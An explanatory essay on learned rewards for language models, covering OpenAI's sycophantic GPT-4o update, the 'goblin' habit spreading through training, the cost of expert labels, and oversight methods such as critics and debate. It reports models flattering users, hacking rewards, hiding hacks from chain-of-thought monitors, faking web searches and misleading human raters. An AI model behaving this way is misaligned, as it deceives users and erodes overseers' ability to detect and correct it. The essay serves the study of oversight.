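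Training with this reward raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on five instruction-following and writing benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4. Three other models gained 7.5 to 8.7 points. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced α during training, so the overall judgment had less influence later, when a policy has had the most time to find gaps in the rubric.

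## Reward errors in released products

The rubric experiments exposed reward errors by using judges that had no part in the training. Companies with released products also have millions of users who may notice an error, but only after the model is in use. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two reward errors that reached ChatGPT. Google has described a related problem in a small training run that was not part of any released model.

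### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

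A new signal can reverse a ranking even when the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If the primary signal has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

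OpenAI does not explain how it turned the ratings into rewards. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers that no user has rated, so a model presumably predicted the ratings. In that case, the reward was learned. But more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the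 positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old version also removed the update's intended improvements, at least temporarily.

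OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to experts' impressions and, when training on feedback, to users' long-term satisfaction. It has not published what any of this cost. The direct repair was quick because OpenAI could return to an older model that worked, but the lasting effect is probably slower, more careful releases.

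### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful error that took far longer to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

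The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which partly explains the difference. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without the creature words that were given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

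OpenAI does not say what produced this reward. Playfulness is hard to define with fixed rules, so a model trained or prompted to judge style probably produced it.

The reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in those examples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in examples without the instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in others.

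OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which the habit spreads through text that developers reuse for training:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of these answers mention goblins, so training makes the word more likely along with the playful style.
3. The word appears in more of the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some rollouts as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model that learns from these examples uses the word more readily.

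The fourth step lets the habit outlast the reward. A model that imitates a good answer also learns its incidental features, whether or not anything still rewards them. If developers then train on that model's answers, they can pass the habit on again. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, and on further investigation found an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

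Direct evidence shows that the reward favoured creature words. It is less clear how much of the later spread came from shared weights and how much from reused text, because OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one and kept the other.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still had the fault. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The repair took about four months from the first measurements. OpenAI also gained new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

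### Training on written reasoning

Flattery and goblins appeared in answers that users could read. Google's case concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, because it often explicitly describes the shortcuts a model takes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning (main results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

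If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who searched only for hacking terms would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

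In the passage Cheng quotes, Google does not say whether the pressure came from a learned judge or a program. A program that searched for suspicious words could have had the same effect, so the case is better evidence against scoring a model's reasoning than against learned rewards in particular.

The run did Google little direct harm because it was small and outside production. But developers who want to keep reasoning informative have to keep such pressure out of training, which means continuing to give up some learned rewards. A monitor that can recognise reward hacking would be an obvious source of reward, for example, but according to Google's report, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids using its monitors' outputs as a training signal.

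A similar problem arose by accident in models that OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found runs in which the reward process had access to the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

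Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the graders in this case were language models. Redwood had seen a draft of OpenAI's account and mostly agreed with it. One affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. But Redwood points out that training on this scale could amplify an effect too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the models learned to leave out worrying thoughts, such as a goal of gaining power. Redwood also notes that Anthropic had accidentally exposed reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

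### Whether developers find the errors in time

On a pessimistic reading, these cases show that learned rewards are unreliable at scale. OpenAI had extensive tests and experienced staff, but still released a model that millions of people found too flattering. It had combined signals that each looked useful, and nobody foresaw their combined effect. The goblin reward affected the model's behavior in settings where OpenAI had never applied it. As developers add more reward signals and reuse more of their models' text, they create more ways for a small error to spread.

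On an optimistic reading, OpenAI found both faults in ChatGPT and removed their causes without giving up learned rewards. Neither repair seems to have cost nearly as much as training a new model from scratch. Alternatives to learned rewards might not have avoided such faults either. DPO more than doubled sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3, and imitation helped carry the talk of goblins into GPT-5.5. Policies also exploit programs that check answers.

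The evidence better supports the optimistic reading for faults that users can see. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, and the goblins were mostly a nuisance. Hidden faults are more worrying. OpenAI released several generations of Instant models before its automated system found that graders had been reading the models' reasoning. If that training had taught the models to conceal something, it would also have made reading their reasoning, one of the main ways to detect concealment, less reliable.

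The published cases are also unrepresentative. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* (2026) argues that OpenAI noticed the goblins because the fault involved a single noun, which is easy to search for. A reward that slightly changed how often a model used its tools, or how confident it sounded, would be much harder to spot. The essay concludes that rewards probably affect unintended settings far more often than the known cases suggest. This is plausible, but the essay has no data on how often it happens.

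A less conspicuous error in GPT-5.1 gives the argument some support. Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum, quotes OpenAI's account of a training bug that rewarded superficial web use. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. This made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. A user who received a correct sum would have had little reason to suspect this. OpenAI found the habit with tests based on real ChatGPT traffic and included a test for it in its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

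Companies are also more likely to write about an error once they understand it and have a fix to report, which makes their record of repairs look better than it is. But nobody publishes an investigation of a reward that worked as intended, so a list of failures is little help in estimating how often learned rewards fail.

Outside tests avoid part of this problem, because the tester chooses a behaviour and measures it in every model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Models from several other developers, including Nvidia and Moonshot, had rates of at least 10%. Some developers can evidently keep a known fault rare. But Gray Swan attributes much of this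 cheating to training that rewards a model for passing a check, so the results may reflect checkable rewards as much as learned ones.

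## Tasks that people cannot easily judge

Users could recognise flattery and stray mentions of goblins without special training, but they would find it much harder to recognise a subtle mistake in a chip design. Reward learning assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. This may stop being true as systems improve, which is the main reason to expect trouble. If raters can't tell good work from bad, training the reward model on more comparisons only makes it reproduce their mistakes more precisely.

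### Where judging stops being easier

Some work is beyond the rater's expertise. Leike and colleagues give machine code, corporate networks and folded proteins as examples of things that people can't evaluate unaided. A rater who can't follow the substance of an answer may judge it by its length or confident tone instead.

Other tasks have effects that appear only later. Leike and colleagues mention introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, and business strategies also take time to show results. A rater can score the plan immediately, but the reward is then based on a forecast. If the rater instead waits three months for results, the developer gets four rounds of feedback a year, whereas the Atari raters could correct a bad habit within a single training run.

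Training can also make persuasive wrong answers more common. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve all of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They approve 68% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve half of them, overall approval rises to 80% although the policy is no more accurate. Judging an answer may be harder than doing the task when training has selected the answer for approval, even if judging an honest attempt is easier.

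### An experiment on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward was itself a program, meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each answer.

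The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and the full story, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved more of their answers, including more of the wrong ones:

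| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Models rewarded for true correctness misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

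The reading results have a serious weakness. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training code cut each story to about 482 tokens, although the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

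The critics repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning, and they gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table, but they found that the code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

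The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a competent developer would give both models the story. It is more relevant to tasks that are too hard for the judge, because a reward model that can't see the story is much like a rater who can't check a technical claim. When the critics gave the reward model the missing information, the policy learned to answer correctly, so giving judges more help may be a better remedy than abandoning learned rewards.

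### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed to provide that help with recursive reward modelling, using already trained systems as the judge's helpers. Suppose a developer wants a model to write 80-page technical reports on whether a city's water network could survive a drought, including the code for its simulations. Training could go as follows:

1. Developers train three helpers by ordinary reward learning. One looks for evidence for or against each factual claim, another runs the code and compares the results with the report's tables, and the third marks unclear passages. People can judge the helpers' work because each finding is short and specific.
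2. The policy writes two reports on the same question.
3. The helpers examine both. They find four unsupported claims in report A, and an error in report B's code that changes its main result.
4. A person reads the findings and checks the passages concerned. The four claims turn out to be minor, but the error overturns B's conclusion, so the person prefers A.
5. A reward model learns from many such choices, and the policy trains on its scores.
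6. The trained report writer becomes a helper for a larger task, such as judging a 30-year plan for the region's water supply, and the process repeats.

The person never has to read 160 pages closely. Each helper's task must be narrower and easier than the task it helps to judge, or the process only moves the difficulty to another task. Leike and colleagues add that training all the systems together may work better in practice, and that the systems could be copies of one model.

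The argument for the method resembles a proof by induction. People can judge the simplest helpers reliably. If people with reliable helpers can judge the next system, that system will also be reliable and can help them judge the one after it. Leike and colleagues also extend their analogy with complexity theory. Ordinary reward learning looks for a report that a person would approve, while reward learning with a helper looks for one that withstands every possible objection. The helper searches for the strongest objection, and the person judges only that one. More levels of helpers allow longer chains of proposal and objection, and almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be expressed as a finite chain of this kind. But the analogy assumes that the helper finds the strongest objection, which a trained model may not do.

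Leike and colleagues identify the accumulation of errors as an important open question. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e be the rate of new errors at each level, and let c be the number of errors that each error in the helpers causes at the next level. Then

error at level k = e + c × (error at level k − 1)

If e is 2% and c is 0.5, the error never exceeds 4%, however many levels there are. If c is 1.5, it reaches 26% by the fifth level. A policy in training could push c above 1, because a flaw that the helpers miss even occasionally can become common in its output. Leike and colleagues suggest keeping errors down by using several helpers at once and by training some to look for the others' mistakes. In a small example of the second method, DeepSeek's proof grader uses a second model to check the first one's criticisms.

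Omissions can also cause errors. If no helper considers the cost of the water plan, the policy can produce an unaffordable one, just as a policy can exploit a gap in a rubric. Leike and colleagues propose having one system list what to check and another look for anything missing from that list.

The best number of levels to use is also unclear. More levels make each step up in ability smaller but create more places where oversight can fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses games in which one model oversees another to derive the best number of steps for a given setting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that oversight in those games succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

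### Critics as helpers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early helper that OpenAI built. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores to train a GPT-4 model to write critiques.

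CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, and asked people to review the answers in which it reported a problem. The reviewers lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second rater assessed flawless-rated answers without critiques. The gap may exaggerate the benefit, because the reviewers seem to have looked only at answers that CriticGPT had already flagged.

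CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and found a similar number of real bugs. The experiment did not test whether a policy trained on the improved labels would write better code. McAleese and colleagues called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested several levels of critique on 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions directly. Others read two people's answers and wrote a critique before answering. At the next level, people also saw two critiques of those answers, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels, while the time per person hardly changed.

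Most of that 28-point gain came from using more human effort. A third-level critique draws on about seven times as much effort as a direct answer, and a majority vote of seven direct answers was right 86% of the time, so the critiques themselves added about 8 points.

The researchers then had the same people judge a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder mathematics. Alone, the people scored 44% and the model scored 63%. People who read the model's answers scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques of those answers scored 70%. With a further level of critiques, the score fell to 66%. These differences amount to only a few questions, but they provide no evidence that adding levels keeps helping when the model writes the critiques.

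### Debate with human judges

A critic can find faults in an answer, but the judge may also need to hear the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more wrong answers when they read a one-sided explanation. Explanations that gave both an answer's merits and its flaws produced the least misplaced trust. Debate applies this idea by having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.

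*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, where guessing would be right half the time. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. A weighted vote among several judges after a debate reached 65.3%, so even assisted judges made many mistakes.

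How much debate helps can depend on what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate beat advice from a single model by 15.2 points among those who held mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 points among sceptics.

In Carro and colleagues' comparison, the single adviser had to defend the wrong statement half the time. A developer would instead let raters consult a good model that gives its honest view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with that stronger baseline, and neither found that the assistance tested was better overall than freely consulting a leading model. The researchers knew of no published test in which assisted human judges had beaten that baseline. So debate helps people more than no help or a possibly dishonest adviser does, but it is less clear that it helps more than asking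 a capable model.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

In a large training run, a model would have to judge most of the answers. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. A stronger model solved programming and logic problems and defended its solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In some runs a critic, using the same model as the solver, also gave its opinion. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

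| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings with no gain, but with only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is valuable in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the policy to repeat it. A single critique gave almost all the benefit,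 so the critic need not add much computation.

None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted judge's scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) did, training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were in favour, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results.

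Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The improvement required more training steps, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic and partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. The critic also learned to write at length, which swayed the judge, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. The researchers prompted the judge to grade rather than training it to, so this is borderline evidence for reward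 learning. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on a question of policy or taste.

### One score for hours of work

Models now do work that takes far longer to judge than a mathematics solution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautions that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

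The amount of work has also grown. Infobae reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, so nobody could follow all of it step by step. Checking only the finished product is risky too, because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

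A policy learns little from the final score on a long task, even if the score is accurate. Suppose an agent makes four attempts of 200 actions each, and one succeeds. GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.58 and applies it to every action. If a failed attempt went wrong only at action 120, training still discourages the 119 sensible actions before it. Such errors average out over many attempts, but each attempt may take hours, so learning which actions mattered this way is slow.

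Step-level reward models, also called process reward models, are meant to help by scoring each step. They must learn what a good step looks like. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, finds that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code. They are most useful where each step has a checkable answer, which open-ended agent work often lacks. In a research project, for example, a good step may be an experiment that fails but rules out a bad idea.

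Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, get more information from the program that checks the final result. For a flight booking, the program might check that the agent completed the booking, chose the right route and kept to the budget. VICT records which action settled each of these points and adjusts that action's advantage:

action's advantage = attempt's advantage + λ × traced credit

The traced credit is bounded, and λ sets how much it affects an action's advantage. Suppose the agent books the right route but exceeds the budget, and the attempt's advantage is −0.58. If the purchase has a traced credit of −0.5 and λ is 0.4, the purchase's advantage becomes −0.78. Actions unrelated to the budget keep −0.58. If the method can't reliably link a check to an action, it makes no adjustment.

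With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VICT succeeded on 91.0% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for plain GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate was 81.7%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. The best competing methods for assigning credit reached 87.0% on ALFWorld and 74.7% on WebShop, so most of the gain does not depend on VICT in particular.

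VICT needs a program that can check the result, so it strengthens checkable rewards more than learned ones. A developer could try to trace credit through a rubric similarly, but Li and colleagues warn that ordinary-language criteria can be unreliable when no program or recorded evidence backs them up. For open-ended work, people or models would still have to judge the steps, perhaps with help from critics. The experiments on assisted judging give little guidance on how well that would work because they used short arguments, single solutions and pieces of code that a contractor could review in about an hour.

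## What reward learning would have to cost and deliver

A rater can choose between two short chat answers in minutes, but an expert may need half a day to judge a long research project. Whether reward learning stays competitive on such projects depends on how the total cost of the judging compares with the cost of other kinds of reward.

### The cost as a sum

All reinforcement learning pays for the policy's rollouts. Reward learning adds

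added cost = N × c + T + R × s + k × (n × c + T) + A

- N × c is the cost of the first labels, with N judgments at c dollars each.
- T is the cost of training the reward model once.
- R × s is the cost of scoring R rollouts at s dollars each.
- k × (n × c + T) is the cost of keeping up with the policy, through k rounds of retraining with n new judgments in each.
- A is the cost of auditing, which means checking independently that high-scoring outputs are good.

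For checkable rewards, the sum is shorter:

added cost = E + M × b + A

E is the cost of the environments, which are the software the policy works in, such as a copy of a shopping website. M is the number of tasks, and b is the cost of each task, including the program that grades it. Running the grading program usually costs little.

Checkable tasks still need auditing and replacement. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said checking for it takes many iterations. Tasks also become less useful as the policy improves. Developers want a policy to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time.

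### What developers spend

Most public figures are estimates, and they rarely separate reward learning from other uses of human work. According to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 report on the data industry, investors and insiders put AI companies' spending on training data at over $10 billion that year, nearly all of it from about five companies. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates about $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' own efforts, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. These totals also cover demonstrations, rubrics and checkable tasks, so spending on reward learning must be lower.

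Much of this spending pays for experts' time. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs training environments.

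For checkable tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 each, and up to $20,000 for rare, complex software tasks. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

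Whether these sums are large depends on the comparison. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the major labelling companies' 2024 revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of six leading models. That comparison leaves out the experiments before a final run, and total computing budgets are far larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion of environments would equal about 8% of a year's spending.

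The share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning also matters, because scoring raises the cost of that part. DeepSeek-R1's supplement gives an unusually complete breakdown. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, generating examples for imitation took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. Renting the total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost about $294,000, not counting earlier experiments on smaller models. Pretraining the base model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so this later training added about 5%. If scoring had made the later training 10% more expensive, the total training cost would have risen by about 0.5%.

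The share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning is probably higher now, but there is little public evidence. Around the time of OpenAI's o3 model, SemiAnalysis still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, and Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. If the share were half, the same 10% overhead would add 5% to a developer's total computing.

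### An invented example

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 judgments. They cost $250,000 at $5 each, but $20 million if each one takes an expert four hours at $100 an hour. Four hours might be enough to judge a project that would take a person 40 hours.

The rest of the calculation assumes that the developer retrains the reward model four times, with 10,000 new judgments each time, and that each training run costs $50,000. It also assumes that auditors give second opinions on another 5,000 pairs at the same price per judgment, and that the policy produces a million rollouts.

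Plesner and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B to score medical answers. It processed about 5,500 tokens per answer and cost $0.45 per thousand answers, or about eight cents per million tokens. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicted that rollouts on demanding tasks would soon average half a million tokens. At the same rate, reading one of those rollouts once would cost about four cents, if a model that cheap could evaluate it.

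| Cost | Short answers | 40-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 judgments | $250,000 | $20,000,000 |
| First training of the reward model | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Scoring a million rollouts | $450 | $41,000 |
| Four rounds of retraining | $400,000 | $16,200,000 |
| Auditing | $25,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | about $725,000 | about $38.3 million |

For the long projects, human judgments make up 99% of the total. Better hardware or a more efficient reward model would hardly reduce it.

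Checkable tasks would be much cheaper here, if they existed, because a program can score every attempt, while reward learning requires the developer to pay an expert $400 for each comparison of two attempts. Erdil and colleagues assume that a policy attempts each task 64 times per run and that developers use a task in five runs, which makes 320 rollouts per task. A million rollouts would then need 3,125 tasks, which would cost between $625,000 and $6.25 million at $200 to $2,000 each. Ten environments at $300,000 each would raise the upper figure to $9.25 million, about a quarter of the cost of reward learning.

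Erdil and colleagues use the same assumptions to argue that developers should spend more on each task. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of half a million tokens each cost $480, and five runs cost $2,400, so a badly made $100 task would waste far more in computing than it saved. They sell such tasks, which gives them an interest in the conclusion. They also value computing at what customers pay for it, not at what it costs the developer. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At a similar margin, the $2,400 of computing would cost the developer about $360, although a company short of computing power gives up the full $2,400 in sales when it uses that computing for training.

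When no program can check the work, the alternative to reward learning is imitation. An expert needs 40 hours to demonstrate a 40-hour project, which costs $4,000, ten times as much as judging one. On these figures, reward learning is more expensive than the alternative only for projects that a program can check.

Training competitiveness also depends on time. The first 50,000 judgments take 200,000 hours, or a month's work for 1,250 experts. Those experts would need another 32 working hours for each round of retraining. If none of this overlapped with other work, it would take about 1.8 months, and a developer with a three-month lead would still be ahead. With 500 experts it would take 4.5 months, and the developer would lose that lead. Hiring many qualified people quickly may therefore matter more than the $38 million cost, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

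### What changes when AI writes the labels

A leading model could compare two half-million-token projects for about $6, at the per-token rate that Plesner and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6. If AI made 90% of the judgments in the example and experts made the rest, the total would fall from $38.3 million to about $4.6 million, which is within the cost range for checkable tasks. Experts would account for $3.8 million of that.

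Saving on human labels introduces errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' answers to college chemistry questions, and it agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of criteria. Showing it five graded examples raised agreement to 80.7%. In an earlier study, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the human grades had reached 86.8%. Training on human labels can therefore still produce more accurate grading than instructing a general model.

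The effect of the errors depends on their pattern. Suppose the AI picks the worse project 20% of the time, at random. Each label then carries 60% of the signal of a correct one, so the developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels for the same precision. That would add about $1 million to the cost in the example, and AI labels would still be cheap.

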